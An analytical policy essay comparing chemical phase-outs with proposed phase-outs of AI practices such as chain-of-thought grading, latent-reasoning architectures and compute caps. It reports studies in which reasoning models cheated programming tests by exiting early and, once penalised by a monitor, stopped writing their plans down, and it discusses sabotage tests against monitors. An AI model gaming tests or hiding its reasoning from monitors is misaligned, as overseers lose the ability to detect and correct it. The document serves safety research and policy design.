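# Designing scheduled phase-outs for dangerous AI development practices

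## What a scheduled phase-out is and where the method comes from

A scheduled phase-out is a binding programme that eliminates a substance or practice in dated steps, sometimes with named exemptions. Governments have used the method mostly on chemicals and fuels. The UN's Ozone Secretariat reports that they have phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances under the Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty. By 2021, separate national laws had removed lead from petrol for road vehicles in every country. More recently, some writers on AI policy have cited these cases as precedents for stopping kinds of AI development that they consider dangerous.

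The dates in a schedule give people who depend on the old product time to change over. They also set the day its market closes, so a manufacturer can justify spending money on a replacement. Neither benefit matters much if everyone can do without the product immediately, and a government then has simpler tools.

### Bans, phase-downs, moratoria and licences

An immediate ban ends a practice, as a phase-out does, but without a schedule. In August 2024 the US Environmental Protection Agency immediately suspended every registration of the weedkiller DCPA because exposure during pregnancy could harm the unborn child. It was the agency's first such emergency order in almost forty years, which suggests that regulators rarely think they can act this way.

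A phase-down follows dated steps, like a phase-out, but ends at a low level above zero. The standard example is hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), the gases in most modern air conditioners. Under a 2016 amendment to the Montreal Protocol, countries will cut them by 80 or 85 per cent and then stop. A low remaining level is tolerable when the harm grows with quantity, as warming does, but it would be much less so for a practice where one training run could produce a dangerous model.

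A moratorium suspends an activity for a set time, or until someone meets a condition, and leaves open what happens afterwards. The British government halted fracking for shale gas in England in 2019 after earth tremors near a drilling site, lifted the halt in September 2022 and restored it a month later. Because the halt could be lifted, drillers had good reason to keep their sites and wait.

A licence allows named holders to carry out an activity under certain conditions. Countries in the Montreal Protocol, for example, license imports and exports of the chemicals it controls. Licensing alone sets no end date for the activity, but in a phase-out, governments use licences to share out a shrinking allowance.

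Real programmes move between these categories. The Montreal Protocol began as a phase-down. Its 1987 text only required governments to halve the main chemicals, and they later moved to a full phase-out.

### The ozone treaty, leaded petrol and the Stockholm Convention

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap, stable gases that manufacturers put into refrigerators, air conditioners and spray cans. Because they are stable, CFCs last long enough for air currents to carry them into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart, according to NOAA (2026), the US ocean and atmosphere agency. The freed chlorine destroys ozone, the gas that shields life on the ground from ultraviolet light. Bromine compounds have a similar effect.

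Two chemists at the University of California predicted in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons would deplete the ozone layer. The blog essay *Lessons from Ozone* recounts how manufacturers paid for counter-research and lobbied against regulation over the next decade, and how their resistance collapsed within two years of a 1985 British Antarctic Survey report of severe thinning over Antarctica. The account is tidy, but its dates matter to anyone hoping to repeat the success. The Montreal Protocol came thirteen years after the prediction and only two years after a measurement that was very hard to dispute. Whoever drafts an AI phase-out may have to work from evidence closer to the 1974 prediction than to the 1985 measurement.

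Two dozen countries and the European Community signed the treaty in 1987. Every other country has since joined, and governments have repeatedly added chemicals and brought deadlines forward. But the atmosphere responds slowly. The treaty's full scientific assessment comes out every four years. The 2022 edition projected that ozone would return to 1980 levels by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, according to *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* from the World Meteorological Organization, which co-sponsors the assessment. The next edition is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

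The 2026 ozone hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA attributed this to an unusually strong polar vortex, the ring of wind that holds cold air over Antarctica, and still expects recovery later this century. Because the ozone hole varies from year to year and responds to the treaty only after decades, governments have to judge whether the treaty is working by tracking production of ozone-depleting chemicals. The negotiators left out chemicals that factories use up as raw material for other chemicals, because they assumed little would escape. Emissions from those uses could delay recovery at middle latitudes by about seven years, according to a *Nature Communications* study reported in Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026).

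HFCs are the treaty's best-known case of regrettable substitution, which means replacing a banned thing with another that does similar or new harm. Manufacturers adopted HFCs because they do not deplete the ozone layer, but they are powerful greenhouse gases. By 2016 consumption was growing by 10 to 15 per cent a year, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026). That October, governments meeting in Kigali, Rwanda, agreed the phase-down described above. Developed countries began cutting in 2019 and a first group of developing countries in 2024; the rest start in 2028. By October 2026, 175 of the protocol's 198 parties had ratified the amendment. World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell the next year. The Ozone Secretariat estimates that the phase-down will avoid up to 0.5°C of warming by 2100.

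Countries phased out leaded petrol without a treaty. From the 1920s, refiners added tetraethyl lead to petrol to stop engines knocking, and car exhaust spread the lead wherever people drove. Lead damages children's brains even at low doses. Rich countries began to limit it in the 1970s, partly because it also ruins the catalytic converters that carmakers needed to meet new smog rules. Refiners therefore had to supply unleaded fuel for the new cars, whatever they thought of the medical evidence. A partnership led by the UN Environment Programme took up the campaign in 2002, when 117 countries still sold leaded petrol. Algeria was the last to stop, in July 2021. The UN programme estimates that the change prevents more than 1.2 million premature deaths a year. Many small piston-engined aircraft still burn leaded fuel.

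Governments adopted the Stockholm Convention on persistent organic pollutants in 2001. These are carbon-based chemicals that break down very slowly, travel long distances and build up in the fat of animals and people. Examples include the insecticide DDT and polychlorinated biphenyls (PCBs), once a common insulating fluid in electrical transformers. The convention covered 12 chemicals at first and 37 by 2025, but this count is a poor measure of how much of each chemical is gone. Success is harder to sum up than in the ozone case because there is no single indicator like the ozone layer's recovery, and large quantities of PCBs remain in old equipment.

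### The parts that recur

The three programmes differ a good deal in legal form, but a designer can take each of them apart into much the same pieces.

| Part | Ozone treaty | Leaded petrol | Stockholm Convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| List: what the rules cover | Nearly 100 ozone-depleting chemicals, and HFCs since 2016 | Lead additives in road fuel | 12 chemicals at first, 37 by 2025 |
| Baseline: the past level from which cuts run | Each country's own production and consumption in set years | Usually none; limits on lead per litre or gallon | Usually none |
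| Steps: the dated limits | Percentage cuts | Falling lead limits, then zero | Expiry dates on permitted uses |
| Exemptions | Raw-material and essential uses | Piston aircraft | DDT against malaria, among others |
| Finance | A dedicated Multilateral Fund | Mostly refiners and motorists | The Global Environment Facility, a general environmental fund |
| Reporting | Yearly national data | Refiners' returns to national regulators | National reports every four years |
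| Review | Regular scientific and technical assessments | Revision by national regulators | An expert committee that vets new candidates |

The entries in the baseline row vary the most. A percentage cut needs a measured starting point, and only the ozone treaty uses one throughout. A limit on lead per litre needs no baseline, because an inspector can test the fuel at the pump. Which approach an AI rule could copy depends on what can be measured, which depends on how developers make a model.

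### How a frontier model is made

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest general capability of its time. It consists of a file of numbers called parameters, often hundreds of billions of them, and a fixed recipe for combining those numbers with what the user types. Developers set the parameters by training the model in stages, rather than writing them by hand.

Pretraining is the first stage and usually the largest. Given a stretch of text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or word fragment). The training program then adjusts all the parameters to make the actual next token slightly more probable, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. This produces a useful system because predicting text well requires learning grammar, facts and a fair amount of reasoning.

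The number of arithmetic operations in all this is the training compute, which researchers count in FLOP (floating-point operations). A rule of thumb for the usual kind of model is

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Making a prediction takes about two operations per parameter for each token, and working out the correction takes about four more. Meta's Llama 2, a model of July 2023, had 70 billion parameters in its largest version and trained on 2 trillion tokens. That gives 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (2 × 10¹²), or about 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP.

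Next comes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, such as fixing a program or solving a maths problem, and a grader scores the attempts. The grader may be a person, an automatic test or another model. Training then makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. The developer chooses the tasks and the scoring but not how the model succeeds, so training rewards a trick that fools the grader as readily as it rewards an honest solution.

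Current models usually write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The chain of thought helps them with hard problems, and overseers can read it. Developers can have the grader score only the final answer or the reasoning as well. If it scores the reasoning, the model may learn to write reasoning that scores well without changing its actual approach.

Developers now use finished models to help make new ones. The models write training code, run experiments, and produce and grade training data. If this goes far enough, it becomes recursive self-improvement, a repeating loop in which AI systems do the research that makes the next AI systems more capable. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a textbook chapter on AI safety, lists as one danger that such a loop could raise capabilities faster than people can understand or control the results.

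### Practices and capabilities

A practice is something a developer does in making a model, such as scoring the chain of thought, training with more than a certain amount of compute, or letting one model run the research for the next. A capability is something the finished model can do. Grey and Segerie discuss deception and autonomous replication (a model copying itself to other computers and keeping itself running) as dangerous capabilities. They stress that these can arise without anyone aiming for them. The same increases in compute and data that make a model better at programming may also enable it to write the code for its own replication.

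The difference matters a lot for a phase-out because a developer can stop a practice on a given date, and an inspector can in principle ask whether it has stopped. But the developer can't simply decide that its next model will lack a capability, because the capability may arrive along with skills that customers want and may be discovered only when somebody tests for it after training.

The Stockholm Convention covers both kinds of problem. Factories made PCBs on purpose and sold them, so governments could set end dates for their use. Dioxins form unintentionally when waste burns and in some industrial processes, and for these governments promised continuing reductions, with elimination where feasible. Many dangerous capabilities look more like dioxins, but the comparison breaks down where a developer trains a skill deliberately. If a company rewards its model for breaking into computers,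 the whole purpose of the practice is to produce that capability, so a rule against the practice is close to a rule against the capability.

So the workable option is often to limit a practice because of the capability it tends to produce. Compute thresholds are the most familiar attempt at this, and the ozone comparison entered AI policy through one of them.

### The 2023 MAGIC proposal

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposed an international facility with the sole right to develop advanced AI. Everyone else would face a global moratorium on training runs above a set amount of compute, with a suggested limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. Member states would require cloud-computing companies to block larger runs. The paper also outlined a version with two thresholds, in which runs above the lower one would need official oversight and runs above the higher one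 would be illegal by default.

They chose compute because it is physical, easy to detect, and needed by every kind of AI. This is a fair parallel with chemical control, where officials count tonnes leaving a factory. They also saw that the parallel could fail because better algorithms let developers get more capability from the same compute, whereas a tonne of CFC does the same damage every year. They therefore proposed lowering the threshold over time.

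At the end of the paper, Hausenloy and colleagues cite the CFC phase-out as evidence that countries can act together against a dangerous technology. In a footnote, they add the precedent of leaded petrol, where the safer fuel was at first less competitive but later overtook the old one. They present the move from CFCs to "the safer HFC technology" as a successful outcome, but omit that governments had met in Kigali seven years before the paper to start cutting HFCs as well.

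MAGIC also differs from its precedent, the ozone treaty, which let production continue for years under falling limits. MAGIC would have stopped developers all at once, at a level the industry had already passed. Llama 2 fell just under the proposed limit, but outside estimates put GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that March, at roughly twenty times the limit. The proposal has no baseline or dated steps, and it expressly leaves out political feasibility and the details of enforcement. In the terms used for chemicals, it is a moratorium for most developers combined with a licence for one.

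The harder difference is what would replace the old technology. Refrigerator makers could switch to another gas and keep selling refrigerators. Hausenloy and colleagues hoped their facility would develop AI that is safe by design, but conceded that there was little empirical evidence for such designs yet, and that the candidates they named could not compete with conventional models given more compute.

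## Choosing and defining the practice to be phased out

A phase-out covers only what its legal text names, and chemical law usually names individual substances in an annex. The first annex of the Montreal Protocol listed five CFCs and three halons, bromine compounds used to put out fires. It also gave each substance's ozone-depleting potential, the damage a kilogram does to the ozone layer compared with a kilogram of CFC-11. Governments multiply the tonnes of each substance by this number and add up the results separately for CFCs and halons, so a producer can decide which gas in each group to cut first.

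An entry of this kind leaves little room for dispute, because a chemist with ordinary equipment can determine whether a molecule has the listed structure. The drawback is that governments have to amend the treaty to add a new chemical, and an amendment binds only the countries that ratify it.

The negotiators of the Stockholm Convention expected its list of chemicals to grow, so they set criteria for new entries. Any member government can nominate a chemical, and a committee of 31 experts screens it for four properties.

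| Property | Usual evidence |
|---|---|
| Persistence | A half-life above two months in water, or above six months in soil or sediment |
| Bioaccumulation | A concentration in aquatic animals more than 5,000 times that in the water around them |
| Long-range transport | Findings far from any source, or a half-life in air above two days |
| Toxicity | Signs of harm to people or wildlife, or data that suggest it; no fixed number |

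The committee can accept other evidence when a figure is missing. If the chemical passes, the committee judges whether it is likely to do enough harm far from its source to justify global action, and then looks at alternatives and the cost of control. The member governments make the final decision. The process took four years for the insecticide chlorpyrifos, from nomination in 2021 to listing in 2025.

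This procedure is attractive for AI because it screens chemicals mostly on properties, such as half-life, that experts can measure before anyone has counted victims. Under the convention, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to stop a nomination. An AI list would need comparable properties of training methods that experts can measure before a method causes an accident, and so far there are very few.

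### Narrow lists and whole classes

Listing chemicals by name gives manufacturers a reason to look for the most similar unlisted chemical. Refrigerant makers did this twice under the ozone treaty. They replaced CFCs partly with hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which break down sooner and so carry less chlorine to the stratosphere, and then moved to HFCs, which contain no chlorine.

| Gas | Ozone-depleting potential | Warming per kilogram over 100 years (CO₂ = 1) | Governments agreed controls |
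|---|---|---|---|
| CFC-12 | 1.0 | 10,900 | 1987 |
| HCFC-22 | 0.055 | 1,810 | 1992 |
| HFC-134a | 0 | 1,430 | 2016 |

Per kilogram, each step was an improvement on both measures. HFCs still became a regrettable substitution because the world used so much of them and the treaty's stated purpose was to protect ozone. Anyone who judged substitutes by ozone-depleting potential alone had no grounds to reject HFC-134a.

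The chain of replacements may not be over. Carmakers have largely replaced HFC-134a with HFO-1234yf, a gas that causes almost no warming. In the air it turns into trifluoroacetic acid, which falls with rain and hardly degrades. Under the broadest definitions, both gases are PFAS, a large family of fluorine compounds found in non-stick pans, waterproof clothing and firefighting foam. Many PFAS stay in the environment for a very long time, and several are toxic.

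Governments have mostly regulated PFAS a few at a time. The Stockholm Convention listed PFOS in 2009, PFOA in 2019 and PFHxS in 2022. Meanwhile, DuPont had replaced PFOA with a related chemical, GenX, which was later found to damage the liver in animal studies. To avoid regulating each substitute separately, Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden proposed in January 2023 that the EU restrict the whole family. Their proposal defines PFAS by structure, as roughly any molecule with a carbon atom that carries two or three fluorine atoms and no hydrogen, chlorine, bromine or iodine. This definition covers more than 10,000 substances.

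A manufacturer can't escape this definition by changing the length of a molecule. But the definition also covers plastics such as Teflon, whose molecules are too large to enter living cells, according to their makers, and materials that chip factories and surgeons rely on. The proposal drew more than 5,600 comments. From the start, its sponsors had offered exemptions of up to 12 years, and in their revised draft of August 2025 they considered options short of a ban for several industries. The dispute shifted from which substances are dangerous to which uses deserve an exception, a question that was not obviously easier to settle.

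An AI regulator would face the same choice with less time to correct a mistake. A chemical company needs years to build a plant for a substitute, whereas an AI developer may need only new code and its next training run. This is a reason to define the practice broadly enough to cover close variants, provided the definition doesn't also cover most ordinary AI development.

### Four tests for an AI target

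The chemical cases suggest four tests for choosing a practice to phase out. Officials should be able to define the practice precisely enough that two inspectors would agree on whether a developer is doing it, as they would agree on a measurement of grams of lead per litre. They should be able to observe the practice, or at least find traces of it. It should be concentrated among a few actors, as CFC production was when a small number of companies made most of the world's supply and DuPont made about a quarter. Ending the practice should also reduce a harm that the drafters have stated in advance, even after accounting for what developers will do instead.

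HFCs would have failed the last test if negotiators had stated the harm more broadly. For the two candidates that concern a model's reasoning, "developers grade the chain of thought" states the harm too narrowly. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) offers a better starting point. It defines monitorability as how well people can tell, from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. If the harm is stated as a loss of monitorability, a regulator can judge substitutes by it too.

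| Candidate | Definable? | Observable? | Few actors? | Would ending it reduce the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Reinforcement learning that rewards or penalises the chain of thought | Yes, with some hard edges | Only inside the developer | Yes, at the frontier | Partly; other training pressures reach the reasoning too |
| (b) Architectures with much latent reasoning | Mostly, through a measure of depth | From the design, before training | Yes | Probably, for the largest changes |
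| (c) Using a new frontier model to build its successor | Poorly; it shades into ordinary coding help | Only from internal records | Yes | Probably, if the rule covers most of the work |
| (d) Training above a compute cap | Yes | Fairly well; large runs need many chips | Yes, but more each year | For a time; better algorithms erode the cap |
| (e) A dangerous capability, such as expert help with biological weapons | Only through disputed tests | After training | At first; copies spread | Yes, if developers can comply |

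Every candidate does well in the column on actors because few companies train frontier models. A listing must still define whom it covers. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026), a plan for public reporting on model design, suggests covering every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public model of six months earlier, including models that a company uses only internally. A rule limited to released products would miss those internal models, and a developer might use its least monitorable models internally first.

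### Grading the chain of thought

The case for listing candidate (a) relies heavily on one experiment. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained a reasoning model on programming tasks, rewarding it when its code passed a set of tests. The model found that it could cheat on most tasks by ending the program before the tests ran, or by raising a signal that made the testing software skip them. It often wrote out the plan in its chain of thought. A weaker model, GPT-4o, caught 95 per cent of these cheats when it could read the reasoning, and 60 per cent when it saw only the actions.

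The researchers then added the monitor to the training, so the model lost reward whenever GPT-4o flagged its reasoning as a plan to cheat. A little of this training led the model to do more honest work. With more of it, the model still cheated at a significant rate but no longer wrote about doing so, and the monitor caught almost none of the cheating.

The penalty fell on visible plans, so the model could avoid it by giving up the trick or by leaving the plan out of its reasoning. The tests still rewarded the trick, so leaving the plan out earned more reward. For this reason, *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) treats penalties on particular content in the reasoning as a general threat to monitoring. The experiment covered one kind of model and one kind of task, so its numbers may not carry over to other training, but the incentive should.

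Training can also change a model's reasoning even when only its answers are graded. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (Drori et al., 2025) identifies two ways this can happen. First, the same parameters produce the reasoning and the answer, so a model that learns to write innocent-looking answers may start to write innocent-looking reasoning. Second, because the answer follows from the reasoning, training that favours a certain answer also favours whatever reasoning tends to come before it.

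Badly chosen rewards seem to have a similar effect. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) describes models trained to pursue the wrong goal in three kinds of task. These models exploited the faulty reward in at least 59 per cent of attempts at coding tasks and at least 93 per cent at the other two kinds, against an average of 5 per cent for control models. Monitors that read the reasoning never scored above 0.34, on a scale from 0 to 1, at recognising what the models were doing. Replacing a weak monitor with a stronger one added only about 0.1. A ban on grading the chain of thought would leave both problems in place.

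Developers have also graded reasoning by accident. Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had exposed the chain of thought to the reward calculation in about 8 per cent of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, according to *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, from the non-profit AI safety group Redwood Research. The same error affected two earlier models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and a separate, much smaller error also affected Opus 4.6. Anthropic had exposed the reasoning of an older model, Opus 4, too, apparently because it had not decided whether to avoid doing so.

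Korbak, Carroll and Baker, writing for OpenAI, refer to the company's "ongoing commitment" not to train directly on the chains of thought of its frontier models. But when OpenAI built a detector and ran it over past training, it found that graders had seen the reasoning in some runs. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, this affected 1.5 per cent of attempts. The company looked for damage and reported none, since the graders' scores hardly depended on whether they could see the reasoning, and a standard monitorability score stayed about level.

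Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* found this mostly reassuring, enough to remove about 80 per cent of the extra worry the news had caused the reviewer. The reviewer still saw perhaps a 3 per cent chance that training had taught the models to stop mentioning rare but alarming things, such as a wish for power, which might not change an average score at all. The reviewer also thought that spillover from training on outputs, and training on text from earlier models, might well matter more than these accidents, and warned activists against focusing too much on direct grading.

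A rule against *deliberate* grading would have missed nearly all of these incidents, so the definition should depend on what the training code does, and intent should matter only for the penalties. One of Redwood's suggestions for finding such errors is to take a sample of attempts, alter only the chain of thought, and recalculate the reward. The definition could use the same test, so that training counts as the listed practice if the reward changes.

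That wording still leaves some cases unclear. Developers often penalise long reasoning to save money, which makes the reward depend on the chain of thought without judging its content. Some also penalise reasoning that switches between languages, which may keep it readable. A drafter would have to allow or forbid each of these by name. Ordinary training on polished examples of reasoning is even harder to classify, because it isn't reinforcement learning but could also teach a model what its reasoning should look like. Redwood also observes that Anthropic's models sometimes reason in the answer itself, which graders have good reason to assess.

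There is also a reasonable argument against the listing, because a complete ban would rule out process supervision, which may prove to be a useful safety method. In process supervision, a grader scores each step of the reasoning so that the model learns sound methods as well as correct results. Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026), from an industry body for large AI developers, advises against training reasoning to "look nice", but only if all else is equal. It allows that process supervision may turn out to be worth the reduction in monitorability.

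### Latent reasoning and how to measure it

Candidate (b) concerns the model's design rather than its rewards. In a standard transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, information passes up through a fixed stack of layers to produce one token. To reason for longer than the stack allows, the model has to write something down and read it back, so long reasoning requires a chain of thought. Other designs remove this need, for example by passing the model's internal numbers straight back to the bottom of the stack with no text in between. Researchers call this latent reasoning, or informally "neuralese".

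Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, turned the difference into a number. The opaque serial depth of a model is the length of the longest chain of calculation it can carry out between one readable point and the next. Their method has four steps:

1. Write the model as a circuit of simple operations, each taking at most two numbers.
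2. Mark the points that people can read, normally the text tokens going in and coming out.
3. Trace every path from one readable point to the next and count the operations along it. Operations that run side by side count once.
4. Take the longest path. A cleverer circuit might do the same job in fewer steps, so the result is an upper bound.

Sums need some care in step 3 because a circuit adds n numbers in pairs, then adds the results in pairs, and so on. This takes log₂ n rounds, rounded up, so adding four numbers takes two rounds and adding a thousand takes ten.

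The paper works through a tiny network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. In the first layer each unit multiplies the input by a weight and then replaces a negative result with zero, for a depth of 2. Each unit in the second layer multiplies four inputs by weights (1), adds the products (2) and again removes negatives (1), for a depth of 4. The output multiplies four inputs (1) and adds them (2), for a depth of 3. The total is

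2 + 4 + 3 = 9.

Now suppose the network runs ten times, each time starting from its previous output. If every output is a readable word, the count restarts with each run and the depth stays at 9. If the outputs are raw numbers that nobody can read, the count continues through all ten runs and the depth is 90.

Real models follow the same pattern on a larger scale. Brown-Cohen and colleagues put the smallest model in Google's Gemma 3 family at 4,490 and the largest at 11,662. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, a paper from Redwood, count differently. They allow each operation to be any function of two 32-bit values, so that several small steps merge into one, and the smallest Gemma comes out at 1,954. They also give a rule of thumb for a standard transformer,

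depth ≈ L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ T⌉ + 17),

where L is the number of layers, d is the width of the model's internal state, T is the longest text it can take in, and the brackets mean rounding up. The smallest Gemma has 26 layers, a width of 1,152 and a maximum of 32,768 tokens. That gives 26 × (44 + 15 + 17) = 1,976, very close to the detailed count. Since the two methods differ by more than a factor of two on the same model, a legal limit would have to specify the counting rules along with the number.

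Both versions depend on what counts as readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave this partly to judgement. Redwood Research sets a more specific but fairly permissive standard, under which a point counts as readable only if it meets three conditions:

- The model first learned to produce ordinary human material there, such as text, code or images.
- Developers have not added new symbols or raw numbers to what it can output there.
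- Nobody has altered the model so that it uses the tokens as a code for something else.

This works like the structural definition of PFAS. Developers have already tried feeding a model's raw internal states back into it, inventing a private vocabulary for it, and blending several tokens into one. A list of named techniques would need a new entry for each variant, but all three fail the second or third condition.

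There is plenty of room to set a limit between ordinary designs and heavy latent reasoning. Among open-source models that reason in text, Redwood found none with a depth above 17,000. If the smallest Gemma took a thousand latent steps in a row, its depth would be almost two million. Redwood expects the depth of ordinary designs to grow by about 22 per cent a year. An arbitrary limit of 50,000, for example, would leave room for more than five years of that growth and still exclude heavy latent reasoning. A regulator could also apply the limit before training starts, because the design determines the depth.

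The measure works less well in some cases. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Pro scores high because it repeats a small normalising calculation many times on just 16 numbers, which can't plausibly contain hidden reasoning. Redwood calls this a flaw in its definition. A looped model, which runs its layers several times for each token, can score anywhere between an ordinary design and a very deep one. The measure also ignores whether the text is readable, so a model's depth stays the same if its reasoning decays into gibberish during reinforcement learning.

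OpenAI reported that the chain of thought of GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, was substantially less monitorable than that of earlier models. According to Davies and Bearman, press reports said Astra had a looped design, which OpenAI has not categorically confirmed. OpenAI's chief scientist said that the depth of its current frontier models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If so, a depth limit set several times above existing designs would not have stopped Astra. Redwood thinks that even a doubling of depth is significant, equal to years of ordinary growth, and that greater depth may have contributed to the drop in monitorability, though nobody outside OpenAI can yet say how much.

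### Using new models to build their successors

The stated harm for candidate (c) is runaway recursive self-improvement. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, warn that it could produce substantially superhuman AI within months or a few years. Faults could also pass from one model to the next. Redwood's review of OpenAI's accident points out that developers train new models partly on the outputs of old ones, so a model that has learned to hide its reasoning might pass this behavior on.

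It is much harder to say where the practice begins, because models already help with almost every stage of development. A rule against all such help would stop most work at a modern AI company. A rule against only "autonomous research" would encourage developers to get around it by having a person approve whatever the models produce. A drafter could list particular uses, such as generating training data or choosing experiments, but the list would be narrow and developers could shift the work to uses it leaves out.

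Defining the practice by the model's age is more promising. Developers could keep using models that outsiders had studied for some time, but they could not use a new, more capable model for AI research until a waiting period had passed. A model's age is easier to check than its degree of autonomy, though inspectors would still depend on the company's own records of which model did what.

### Training above a compute cap

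Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which argues that superintelligent AI built with today's methods would probably lead to human extinction. Under their proposed agreement, countries would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, and an international body would have to approve and monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs below 10²² FLOP would need no permission.

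The main difficulty in defining this candidate is counting computation, and a version of the treaty on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* closes several loopholes. Its *Article IV* sets a lower cap of 10²³ FLOP for post-training, which is any training after the first large stage. Without this lower cap, a developer could add reinforcement learning to an existing model using almost as much computation as the main cap allows. Under *Article II*, all further training of models that predate the treaty counts as post-training, and a training run includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and large searches over settings. Developers must count either the raw number of operations or their equivalent in a standard 16-bit format, whichever is higher, so they gain nothing by switching number formats.

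Scher and colleagues admit that nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, so they chose a low cap. Existing models already exceed it. They estimate that training took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek-R1 and 5 × 10²⁴ for gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI. Under the agreement, people could keep using such models but could not train new ones at that scale.

A compute cap is easy to define because it limits an input, but for the same reason its connection to the harm weakens over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after five years a run at the cap would produce a model that takes 243 (3⁵) times as much compute to train today. The 2023 MAGIC proposal also suggested 10²⁴ FLOP, so the same figure was already about nine times more permissive when MIRI adopted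 it two years later. Progress can also come in jumps, and the transformer design alone may have cut the compute needed by a factor of seven.

MIRI proposes restricting research into better algorithms and letting officials change the thresholds, so the phase-out would cover much more than training runs above a fixed cap. A cap also restricts harmless work, so governments could vote to allow larger runs for purposes such as medicine and self-driving cars. The cap is the easiest of the five candidates to check from outside, because inspectors can count chips and visit sites, and this is probably why drafters keep returning to it.

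### Ending a dangerous capability

The harm from candidate (e) is obvious. It would be better if no model could guide an untrained person through making a biological weapon, but this is hard to turn into an instruction that a developer can follow.

A regulator can define the capability only through a test, such as whether novices plan laboratory work better with the model's help than with a search engine. Results depend on who takes part, how hard the testers try to get the model's best work, and how well a written plan predicts success in the laboratory. Scher and colleagues note that the field cannot reliably predict when dangerous capabilities will appear, and that once a dangerous model exists, controls have to cover its use as well as its training.

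Developers usually train models to decline dangerous requests, but the knowledge may remain, and someone with a copy of the parameters can often remove the refusals with a little further training. A phase-out of the capability itself would have to require that testers cannot recover it, which is much harder to achieve than refusal. Drafters could instead list the training practices that contribute to the capability, such as including detailed papers on dangerous pathogens in the training data or rewarding success at weapons-related tasks, though as with dioxins, they could then promise only to reduce it.

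### Rules on methods and rules on results

A ban on grading the chain of thought, or on deep latent designs, restricts methods. Regulators could instead require a result and let developers choose the method. American smog law did this in the 1970s by limiting exhaust emissions from cars, and most carmakers chose catalytic converters to comply.

The forum post *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese* proposes such a rule for AI. Developers would agree to use a model internally only if it failed to carry out sabotage undetected in a test. Testers give the model an ordinary task and a secret harmful one, then push it to do both without alerting a monitor of similar ability. The monitor may read the chain of thought or use any tool the company uses in practice to inspect the model's internal workings. If the model does both tasks undetected, the company has to improve its monitoring or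 undo whatever made the model harder to monitor.

This helps address regrettable substitution because the test applies to the outcome, whichever new technique a developer has come up with. It also accommodates people who think that grading the reasoning might make models *more* monitorable, or that better inspection tools will make latent reasoning safe, since they would only have to show it. The post's author concedes that deciding how hard testers should push is the trickiest part. Almost any model might pass as a saboteur if testers train it directly against the monitor for long enough, and none will if they barely try.

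In the most forceful reply in the discussion, one participant argued that test results arrive only after the developer has paid for the training run, when staff want to release the model and have a financial incentive to interpret any ambiguity in its favour. Retraining with a different design would be extremely expensive, so the company would be tempted to patch the model and test again. The participant preferred a rule against neuralese designs, or both kinds of rule together, and also argued that sabotage tests cover only the misbehaviour people already know to look for, whereas readable reasoning sometimes reveals things nobody had thought of.

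The proposer answered that it is easier to remove a new design once there is clear evidence against it. That would be true if the evidence came quickly. But the critic suggested that a new architecture might reduce monitorability gradually, by making unwritten reasoning improve faster with each generation. By the time the trend was clear, the company could have built everything around the design.

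Astra gives some support to the worry about timing. OpenAI measured the decline in monitorability, published it, drew heavy criticism and released the model anyway. No binding rule prohibited this, so it is weak evidence of how a company would behave under a legal limit, but it suggests that a bad result alone has limited influence once a model is finished. Lawmakers also have no agreed test to write into law. Davies and Bearman identify five things developers should report, including outside access to the raw reasoning and how much that reasoning helps a monitor. They found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each published only some of this, using methods too different for direct comparison.

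On balance, a method rule looks like the better core for a phase-out. It can apply before a developer spends the money, and the developer knows in advance whether it is complying. But monitorability can fall even when nobody uses a listed method, and this seems to be happening. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports from tests of unreleased models that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute had anticipated. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) found that the ability to reason without writing anything down closely tracks improvements in pretraining.

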